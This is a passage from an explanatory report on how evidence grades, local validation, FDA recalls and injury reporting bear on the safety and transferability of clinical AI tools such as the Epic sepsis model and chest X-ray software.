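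A record needs to give the direction of the evidence separately for each outcome, because a single "positive" would hide the difference between the trial's sensitivity result and its interval cancer result. Each entry also needs a date. After the first 80,033 women, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers could say only that detection had not fallen. In the full trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than those without it. A record based only on the first analysis would understate the later detection result and omit interval cancers.

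## Whether a grade predicts performance at a new site

An evidence grade describes how a tool performed in the places where researchers tested it. Testing at several hospitals, which earns a C1 under GRASP, makes it less likely that a good result was peculiar to one hospital. But the next hospital may differ from all the earlier ones, and the grade gives no estimate of how much that will affect the tool's performance.

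### What changes from one hospital to the next

Tools look better when many of the patients are easy to classify. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a sepsis model on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern United States. The model's c statistic was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. A hospital that wanted the model only for admitted patients should give more weight to the 0.75.

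*Performance of lung cancer prediction models* (Antic, Deppen and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in eight models, which did not generalise well to settings and sites outside their training data. All eight did poorly on nodules that doctors had chosen to biopsy, probably because doctors rarely biopsy the obviously harmless ones.

Software that finds nodules in screening CT scans may miss them in routine ones because the images differ. Screening programmes use thin, standardised slices, while routine scans often have thicker slices, varying radiation doses and signs of other illnesses, according to *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*.

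A hospital can also choose the wrong cut-off. Andersen and colleagues compared chest X-ray tools and found that several had low sensitivity and did worse on subtle findings (reported in Diagnostic Imaging, 2023). They suggested that hospitals may need to adjust a tool's cut-off after installing it, to suit how common and severe the disease is among their patients.

### How rare diseases produce false alarms

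A real tool's alarms, like those of the invented infection alert, are less often right where the disease is rarer. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* reports a test of one commercial tool on 5,722 chest X-rays that family doctors requested at a British centre. Measured against the eventual cancer diagnoses, the tool had a sensitivity of 60.9% and a specificity of 83.3%. The table applies those figures to 10,000 X-rays at four rates of cancer.

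| Patients with cancer | Cancers found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (30%) | 1,827 | 1,169 | 61% |
| 500 (5%) | 305 | 1,587 | 16% |
| 160 (1.6%) | 97 | 1,643 | 5.6% |
| 60 (0.6%) | 37 | 1,660 | 2.2% |

In the third row, the tool detects 97 of the 160 cancers (60.9%) and wrongly flags 1,643 of the 9,840 other patients (16.7%). Of the 1,740 alarms, 97 are real, or 5.6%. This matches the study's result, where the cancer rate was 1.6% and 5.6% of alarms were real.

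The second and fourth rows have almost the same number of false alarms, but the fourth has far fewer cancers to find. Researchers often add extra cancers to a test set so that they don't have to collect thousands of normal images. A company could therefore accurately report that 61% of its tool's alarms were real, while a hospital where 0.6% of patients have cancer would find that about one in 46 was real. The 0.6% rate comes from a British trial of 93,326 chest X-rays, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

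### Seven tools on the same X-rays

Hospitals choosing between similar products rarely have a direct comparison. Maiter and colleagues published one in *Radiology* in May 2026, testing seven commercial tools on 5,235 chest X-rays from adults whose family doctors had referred them to a hospital trust in Sheffield, England. The X-rays were consecutive, so the mix of patients was close to that in routine practice, according to *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*. Seventy-two patients (1.4%) had a confirmed lung cancer that was visible on the X-ray.

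| | Lowest of the seven tools | Highest of the seven tools | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Share of alarms that were real | 1.5% | 28.4% | About 37% |

The figures in a column don't all come from the same tool, and the 37% is calculated from the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity. In patients, the least sensitive tool found 15 of the 72 cancers and the most sensitive found 56. Even with only 72 cancers, that gap is much too wide to be chance. The true sensitivity is plausibly between 13% and 32% for the first tool and between 67% and 86% for the second.

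Part of the gap comes from where each company set its cut-off. The c statistics, which don't depend on a cut-off, varied much less, from 0.80 to 0.94. A low cut-off may suit a tool that moves suspicious X-rays up the queue, while a high one suits a tool that sends patients straight for a CT scan. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, a September 2026 comparison of two tools on 1,707 X-rays, also found that one was more sensitive to nodules and the other more specific.

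All seven tools raised more false alarms than the radiologists, and four also found fewer cancers. Cut-offs can't fully explain why those four did worse on both counts when working alone. They might still help as second readers if they caught cancers that the radiologists missed. Seven specialist chest radiologists wrote 91% of the reports, so the tools might compare better at a hospital without such specialists.

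The tools also often disagreed with each other. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports a kappa of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Depending on the tool, there were between 10 and 2,039 more false alarms than in the radiologists' reports. If each extra false alarm had led to a CT scan, the hospital would have paid between £1,200 and £244,000 per tool.

*Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that all seven tools had a CE mark and one, qXR, also had FDA clearance. A buyer could not have told from the CE mark or the clearance which tool would find 15 cancers and which would find 56. A GRASP grade might not have helped either, because GRASP sets no minimum accuracy. Two tools with results this far apart could both have a C2 from favourable studies at other hospitals.

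All the images in the comparison came from one centre in Sheffield and one X-ray system, so the tool that did best there might not do best elsewhere. The comparison is also limited because Maiter and colleagues had to standardise the tools' differing outputs first.

### Accurate tools in slow services

A tool's effect on care can be even harder to transfer than its accuracy, because it depends on what the hospital does with the tool's output. In the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, five NHS trusts used AI to look for abnormal chest X-rays. On randomly chosen days, the software moved those X-rays to the front of the queue for reporting.

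The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients still waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan, with or without the AI queue. The 13 hours saved were small compared with that wait. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the queue and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither the wait for a CT scan nor the time to diagnosis improved significantly at any of the five trusts.

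In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the trusts in the AI trial lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange follow-up tests. A tool whose only trial took place at a hospital with spare CT slots might earn an A1 that means very little at a hospital without them.

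### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scored patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had reported a c statistic of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

In the best-known independent test, published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers evaluated a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a c statistic of 0.63. At the cut-off used, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. In every 1,000 stays, it would have caught 22 of the 66 sepsis cases and raised 159 false alarms, so about 18% of all stays would have triggered an alert.

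Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order may come too late to be useful.

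Later studies mostly supported the Michigan team's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an average c statistic of 0.65. In one of these studies, which covered nine hospitals, the c statistic ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

At least one Epic model performed almost as well as the company had reported. Patel and colleagues found an average c statistic of 0.79 for Epic's deterioration index, which warns that a patient may need intensive care or die, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. But the figure varied widely between sites, from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in a single study, so the model could perform worse at a given hospital than the average suggests.

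Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of algorithm, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
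|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| c statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that cut-off | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first at all four systems. The first version's c statistics ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

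The cut-offs are the most important figures for another hospital. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's cut-off. The table again shows the effect of prevalence. MetroHealth had the highest c statistic, but a smaller share of its alarms were real than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

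The last row reflects how quickly each hospital gets blood results. In the first hour, the model gives reliable scores only if a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model detected about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%. Doctors may already have suspected sepsis in many of them, so an alert might not have helped much.

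Four health systems would be enough for a C1 grade. The study was not designed to show whether fewer patients died. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to check the model locally. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Drift

A tool can become less accurate at a hospital where it once worked well, even if nobody changes the software. Researchers call this drift. The laboratory may change how it reports a blood test, for example, or the hospital may open a cancer ward and start treating sicker patients.

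Sometimes the tool itself causes the change. Suppose an alert flags 135 patients, 40 of whom would get seriously worse without help. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent this in 10 of the 40. Because the alert helped those 10 patients, the hospital's records show 30 correct alarms instead of 40, and the share of correct alarms appears to fall from 30% to 22%.

An alert can also inflate its own measured accuracy. Doctors who see a sepsis alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used depends partly on those orders. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels after the second version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. Dutta and colleagues found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months and ran the model in silent mode, so staff couldn't react to the scores.

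### When a new version should lose its grade

If the first Epic model's poor results had counted against the second, the second model's grade would have been too low. Carrying over a good grade from an earlier version is more dangerous, because the new version could perform poorly.

Even the second Epic model differed across the four health systems, because each had tuned it on different patients. Wong and colleagues could not say how well it performs without tuning. Their results support Epic's design combined with local tuning, so a hospital that skipped the tuning would have much less evidence to rely on.

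A workable version of the rule that GRASP and NICE's framework both lack would depend on what has changed:

| Change | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|
| New screen layout, same outputs | Accuracy evidence still counts, but usability evidence needs checking |
| New cut-off | Researchers can recalculate accuracy from stored scores, but evidence of impact no longer counts if the number of alerts changes much |
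| Retraining for the same purpose | The grade lapses until the new version does as well as the old one on patients that neither has learned from |
| New type of algorithm, new inputs or new purpose | The tool starts again without a grade |

A company's assurance that an update is minor shouldn't be enough. Phuntsho and colleagues' review of large imaging models found that neither light nor full retraining was consistently better, because results varied with the task and the data. Only 10 of the 705 studies reported calibration or model uncertainty, so even a published test of an updated model may not show whether its risk estimates are still right.

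Grades are even harder to apply to language-model assistants, whose answers can change when a developer replaces the underlying model, edits its standing instructions or adds documents for it to search. Few assistants would keep a grade for long if every change cancelled it, but keeping the grade regardless would leave hospitals relying on trials of software that is no longer sold.

A reasonable compromise is to leave the grade with the dated version that received it and list the tests that later versions have passed. For example, a hospital could keep 200 cases from its own records and run each new version on them before staff use it. The hospital would need to compare results case by case, because even if both versions handle 190 cases well, the new one may fail on 10 that the old one got right, and these could all be drug doses. It would also need to run each case several times, because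 the same question can produce different answers. Companies with an FDA-approved update plan already have to run their own tests, but these may not include cases like the hospital's.

Such tests can't show how doctors will react to a new version. A more fluent assistant might persuade them to accept wrong answers they would have questioned before. An A grade should therefore expire sooner than a C grade.

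### What local testing adds

A hospital can find out whether someone else's model works there without having to build its own. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals test a tool on representative local data, adjust the cut-off if necessary and keep monitoring after installation.

The study by Dutta and colleagues illustrates the first step well. Mass General Brigham trained the second Epic model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters, then ran it silently from March to August 2024 before deciding whether to use it. At a cut-off of 9, the model identified 82.4% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but only 11.4% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It would have flagged about 42,000 of the 198,494 encounters to find about 4,800 of the 5,832 cases. The hospitals could then decide whether they had enough staff to check that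 many patients.

The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. The definition common in research gave 5,832 cases and a c statistic of 0.89. One based on the US government's quality measure gave 2,366 cases and 0.94, and one designed for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and 0.85. A hospital should choose its definition before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one with the best results.

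### The cost to small hospitals

Large health systems have analysts and plenty of patients for testing AI locally. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, published in May 2026, cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, in which 61% tested accuracy locally and 44% tested for bias. The 61% is lower than the 82% that Chang and colleagues found for 2024. Well-resourced hospitals were more likely to run such checks than rural hospitals, hospitals in deprived areas and critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote. A 2025 review, *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, lists shortages of staff, infrastructure, money and data among the reasons rural sites struggle to validate AI.

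More money wouldn't solve the shortage of patients. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals had 11,215 encounters and 102 sepsis cases between them during the study. At that rate, together they would need about ten years to collect the 250,000 encounters the whole system used for training. Each hospital had roughly nine cases a month. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a hospital would need about 290 cases before the change and 290 after it. Each set would take more than two and a half years to collect.

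Software that reads medical images poses the same problem. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a month for family doctors would need more than four years to collect as many as Maiter and colleagues used in Sheffield. It would then have to wait several more months to learn which patients had cancer. By then, the company would probably be selling a different version.

Small hospitals can share some of this work. Project AIR, a European initiative, tested seven lung-nodule tools on the same 386 X-rays from Dutch institutions, and four did better than the human readers (AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI*). The organisers keep the test images confidential so they can reuse them, which would let them check new versions too. The American College of Radiology runs one programme that helps hospitals evaluate imaging AI on their own data and another that helps them monitor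 it in use.

A small hospital can use shared tests to rule out the weakest products, but not to choose a cut-off or determine how many alarms its staff can handle. A few weeks of silent-mode evaluation would settle the question about alarms. To learn how often a product misses cases, the hospital would have to rely on results from hospitals with similar patients and the same version of the software.

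## What grades and recall records show about harm

Recall records and injury reports are the main public evidence on whether well-studied products are less likely to cause harm, which matters to a hospital that can't measure how often a tool misses cases. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product already on the market. Researchers have compared recalls with the validation that companies reported to the FDA, which is a much cruder measure than a GRASP grade.

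### Recalls among 950 devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. They counted each pairing of a recall with a device as one event, so one fault in five models would count five times.

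| Main causes, according to manufacturers | Recall events | Units recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Recently cleared devices may inflate this figure, because a device cleared in 2024 can only have had an early recall. But an analysis that accounted for time on the market showed a similar pattern, with an estimated 3.4% of devices recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. About as many devices had their first recall in the first year as in the next two combined.

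Lee and colleagues also checked whether each device's FDA summary reported no validation, validation on existing data or a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If companies recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, for example, they would have recalled about 8% of those without it.

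### Other explanations for the link

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, because a company may recall a device over a missing warning before it hurts anyone, and a tool whose missed cancers go unnoticed may stay on sale for years. In the review of 691 devices by Lin and colleagues, companies recalled 40 devices 113 times, and software problems accounted for 85 of the recalls (75.2%). The faults included flipped images, a program that could bring up another patient's scan, and grease that left marks on head scans. Only one of the examples given for the 40 devices was software with low sensitivity.

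Sales volume may also explain part of the link. A fault is much more likely to be found in a device used in 5,000 hospitals than in one used in five. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied, but accounted for 91.8% of recall events and 98.7% of recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but larger sales or better complaint-handling systems could produce the same pattern.

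The analysis adjusted for whether a company was publicly listed, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for the number of units sold. Recalls covered 12,193 units on average for devices without reported validation and 6,523 for the rest, so the devices without reported validation may simply have sold more units.

Hardware is another possible explanation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024.

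| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The first two rows show a gap similar to the one in the earlier study. But a scanner with built-in AI has many parts that can fail, and its maker may never have run a clinical study of the AI. Scanners like this could create a correlation between missing studies and recalls even if testing the AI had no effect on the risk of recall.

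The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other factors. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall in the first year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the plausible ranges overlapped almost entirely. Devices with missing information had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall than those with a study, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. They still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was raised.

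Their model may also have adjusted for too much, because it included the problems that users and manufacturers had reported for each device. If poor testing causes problems that lead to recalls, adjusting for those problems hides part of the effect of poor testing. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 factors, the model also had little data to separate the factors' effects. The link between validation and recalls is probably real, but weaker than an odds ratio of 2.8 suggests.

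### Whether each level adds safety

Lee and colleagues found no sign that devices with a prospective trial did better than those tested on old data, as they should if each step up in evidence made devices safer. Recalled devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with retrospective validation and 2.0 for those with prospective validation.

These averages are weak evidence either way. Together with the total of 182 events, they imply that about 45 of the 60 recalled devices had no reported validation. That leaves about 15 in the other two groups combined, too few to rule out a difference of one recall per device in either direction. The averages also cover only devices that were recalled, so they don't measure a device's chance of being recalled.

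The data therefore support the claim that some validation is better than none more strongly than the claim that safety improves steadily with each level. A hospital has some reason to be wary of a product with no reported validation, but no reason to expect fewer recalls from a C1 tool than from a C2 one. Researchers can't yet test whether tools at the highest levels are safer, because Lunde's census found only three devices that had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes.

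### Errors that nobody reports

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Manufacturers must report such events, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports on 36 of the 691 devices they studied, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Companies had recalled 14 of those 36 devices (38.9%), compared with 4.0% of the devices without reports.

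One death and 30 injuries is a very low total for devices cleared over almost 28 years. Some of the devices may well be very safe, but the reporting system is also poor at detecting AI errors. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but in their table even the four most-reported product types account for only 82%.

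A large number of reports doesn't mean a product is dangerous, since its maker may be conscientious about reporting. Nobody records how often people use each device, so the reports can't give a rate of harm. All 943 reports omitted the event's location, and about a third omitted its date. Two reports, both about the glucose monitor, were classed as deaths. In one, the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other, nothing suggested the device was involved.

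Even complete reports would miss many AI errors, because a wrong prediction often doesn't look like a malfunction. Suppose the invented infection alert gives a patient an 80% risk, and the patient is not infected. Nobody would report this, since one in five such patients should be uninfected. If only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% risk were infected, the alert would be badly miscalibrated. But each of the 70 false alarms would look like ordinary bad luck to the doctor who saw it, and someone would have to combine the 100 results to notice the problem.

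Missed diagnoses can also stay hidden until a patient gets worse. In one case that Babic and colleagues describe, a patient had a negative result from a computer analysis of the heart in January 2019. The error was discovered only because the patient later had serious chest pain and another scan. The company traced it to one of its analysts, so even this report did not describe a software fault. Some failures are never reported; for example, doctors who find a tool useless may just ignore it.

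In March 2026 the FDA announced a new platform to replace its device database, with reports published in real time instead of quarterly. This will make reports easier to find but won't reveal errors that nobody has recognised. A project involving ECRI, a nonprofit that runs a reporting network for medical device problems, is more promising. ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Measuring performance across many patients could expose miscalibration that doesn't show up in individual reports. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable.

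### How much rare harm a study can miss

A study may find no serious harm simply because it was too small. If a tool harms a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that all *n* patients in a study escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate of harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The approximation works well for studies of more than 30 patients.

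| Patients studied, none harmed | Highest plausible rate of harm | Patients harmed per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A tool that harmed none of 2,000 patients could still harm 1,500 people if hospitals used it on a million, though the true rate could be much lower, or zero. The highest plausible rate is much higher for small groups. If only 50 of the 2,000 patients had dark skin, the highest plausible rate for that group would be about 6%.

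The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from 2007, recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for it and how long they followed the patients. Neither a test on 100,000 old scans nor a silent-mode evaluation adds anything to *n*, because the tool has no effect on those patients' care. A tool can therefore receive a C1 even if no patient has been exposed to its mistakes.

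A trial of a language-model assistant in Kenya shows how large a study of rare harm would have to be. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers randomly assigned clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of a doctor's work, to treat patients with or without the assistant.

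Reviewers judged that none of the serious adverse events was related to the assistant. The main analysis included 4,693 patients in the assistant group, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 640 related events per million patients. Reviewers could also have missed a connection, for instance if poor advice delayed a diagnosis. Comparing the groups avoids that problem but gives an even less precise answer. Fourteen patients with the assistant and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. The assistant's true effect on the odds of these outcomes could plausibly be anything from a 70% reduction to almost a doubling.

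The researchers estimated that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. They call the assistant safe in their abstract, but warn later in the paper that finding no difference doesn't show equal safety.

### Top grades earned on efficiency

In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers with the assistant wrote better notes, and their patients' antibiotics cost an average of $0.15 less. Treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group, but the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. As with the mammography trial, a GRASP grader could focus on the favourable outcomes and award the tool an A1 without good evidence about safety.

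Efficiency is much easier to measure than rare harm because every patient provides data on it. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether software cuts the time to read a scan by two minutes, when reading times typically vary by about five minutes. About 100 scans in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting the saving. It would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in serious missed diagnoses from 1 to 2 per 1,000 patients. A company could run the first trial in a week and earn an A1 for efficiency even if the software doubled the number of serious misses.

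The A2 grade for Wells' criteria, for example, is based on a study of how efficiently one hospital used its scanner. The Swedish mammography trial is more reassuring, because the researchers checked for missed cancers and measured the work saved. A hospital that sees "A1 - Efficiency" should ask which harms the researchers looked for, and in how many patients.

### How users' behaviour causes harm

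Ren and colleagues found that the most commonly reported type of problem among the 43 recalled devices was with how people used them, which affected 12 devices. Accuracy studies that test only the software can't detect such problems.

One danger is that doctors will rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Real software should be wrong less often, and radiologists may be more careful with real patients, so the effect in practice could be smaller.

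Other studies have found smaller effects. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's output didn't significantly reduce this loss. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), the accuracy of people reading X-rays rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the AI would have to be wrong almost three times in four before it reduced accuracy overall. Even when accuracy improves on average, however, the loss falls entirely on the patients the AI gets wrong.

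The errors may be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose a tool finds 95% of cancers in 900 patients from the majority population and 45% in 100 patients from a minority. It finds 900 of the 1,000 cancers (855 + 45), a respectable sensitivity of 90%, but misses more than half of those in the minority. Over-reliance makes this worse if doctors trust the tool equally for everyone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a real case of hidden subgroup error, in which an algorithm used past spending on care to measure how ill people were and systematically underestimated illness among Black patients.

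Hospitals often rely on a human check to catch such mistakes. Health Data Management reports that Schabacker questioned how much protection this gives if the check is only a brief glance at an X-ray. A hospital could find out by measuring how often its reviewers catch serious errors.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* is a 2026 evaluation of 1,469 patient records from real care at the Kenyan clinics. Doctors found actively harmful advice from the assistant in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, the assistant led clinicians to remove all the risk from their original plans. It may therefore have done more good than harm, but the evaluation didn't measure patient outcomes.

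Clinicians can also rely too little on a tool. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings. The experts rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 195.

People may also stop responding to alerts because they see too many. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, 880 of them with AI that points out possible growths. The table shows how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

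| Position in the doctor's day | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First three procedures | 49.9% | 39.4% |
| Later procedures | 39.9% | 40.9% |

The benefit of the AI disappeared after each doctor's third procedure of the day. Ordinary tiredness probably doesn't explain this, because doctors without AI did as well later in the day as they had earlier. Huang and colleagues suspect alert fatigue, but they inferred it from detection rates and didn't record how doctors responded to each alert. Patients seen later were no worse off than they would have been without AI, unless their doctors had become less careful because they expected the software to help. A trial with two or three procedures per doctor each day would have missed the decline, and could have led to a high grade for a benefit that many patients wouldn't get.

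## Proposals to use graded evidence in place of approval or alongside it

Most reformers would leave the approval decision with regulators but want better evidence before or after it. Their proposals differ in when the evidence is due, who pays for it and what a company loses if the results are bad. Few people openly advocate replacing approval with a grade, but several common complaints about regulators lend some support to the idea.

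### A plan in three phases

Lunde and colleagues, whose census found only three AI devices evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, want staged requirements like those for new drugs.

| Phase | Timing | Study required | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before clearance | Test on existing data from diverse patients, with mandatory demographic reporting | None given |
| 1 | Around clearance | Prospective study in real clinical work, with safety and usability outcomes chosen in advance | 500 |
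| 2 | After clearance | Trial at several centres, with patient-centred outcomes and planned subgroup analyses | 2,000 |

Phase 0 would require little more from companies that already test their devices on previously collected data. The main change would be demographic reporting, which Lin and colleagues found in only 31 of 691 FDA summaries.

The sample sizes are harder to defend. Lunde and colleagues justify the figure of 500 by noting that nearly three-quarters of the trials they found were smaller, but the size of current trials doesn't establish how many patients a study needs. A tool that harmed none of 500 patients could still plausibly harm one in 170.

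For phase 2, Lunde and colleagues cite the standard of evidence for new drugs. They expect these trials to detect differences between patient groups, including minorities, but a trial that gave the tool to 1,000 patients and withheld it from another 1,000 could miss them. If 5% of patients would normally die, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the tool nearly halved the death rate, to about 2.6%. In a minority group that made up a tenth of the patients, about five of the 100 without the tool would die. Even if none of the 100 with it died, the difference would not be statistically significant.

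They also want the FDA to require companies to register prospective trials before it clears any class II or III AI device. A company could apparently register a trial, get clearance and only then enrol patients, so the clearance would still depend on old data.

The plan doesn't require the FDA to withdraw a device that fails in phase 2. Insurers would apply pressure by paying only for demonstrated benefit, and hospitals by keeping lists of vetted tools, as they do for approved drugs. Federal grants could help with phase 1, but the plan names no funder for the much more expensive phase 2 trials. For updates, it calls for change plans agreed in advance, strict version records and triggers for retesting.

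### Clearances that expire

After their study of recalls, Lee and colleagues suggested a tougher penalty, under which clearances would expire after a set time unless backed by confirmatory data. They don't specify the time limit, the type of study or the result that would count as confirmation.

The time limit would be hard to set. Germany normally gives health apps 12 months to prove a benefit, but researchers were still setting up the main study of DERM, the skin cancer tool, 15 months after NICE recommended its early use. A five-year limit would give companies enough time but also let an ineffective tool spread to hundreds of hospitals.

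The FDA would also need a rule for devices cleared by comparison with one whose clearance later expired. Suppose five fracture detectors used the same predicate, and its clearance lapsed. Letting the five keep their clearances would leave them dependent on an unproven device, while revoking them would take five competing products off the market because of one company's failure. Giving each device its own deadline and study would avoid both problems but would cost much more in total.

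One great advantage of an automatic deadline is that the company has to act to keep its product on sale, whereas under the present system the authorities have to act to remove it. Their follow-up can be slow. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

### Models built in academic hospitals

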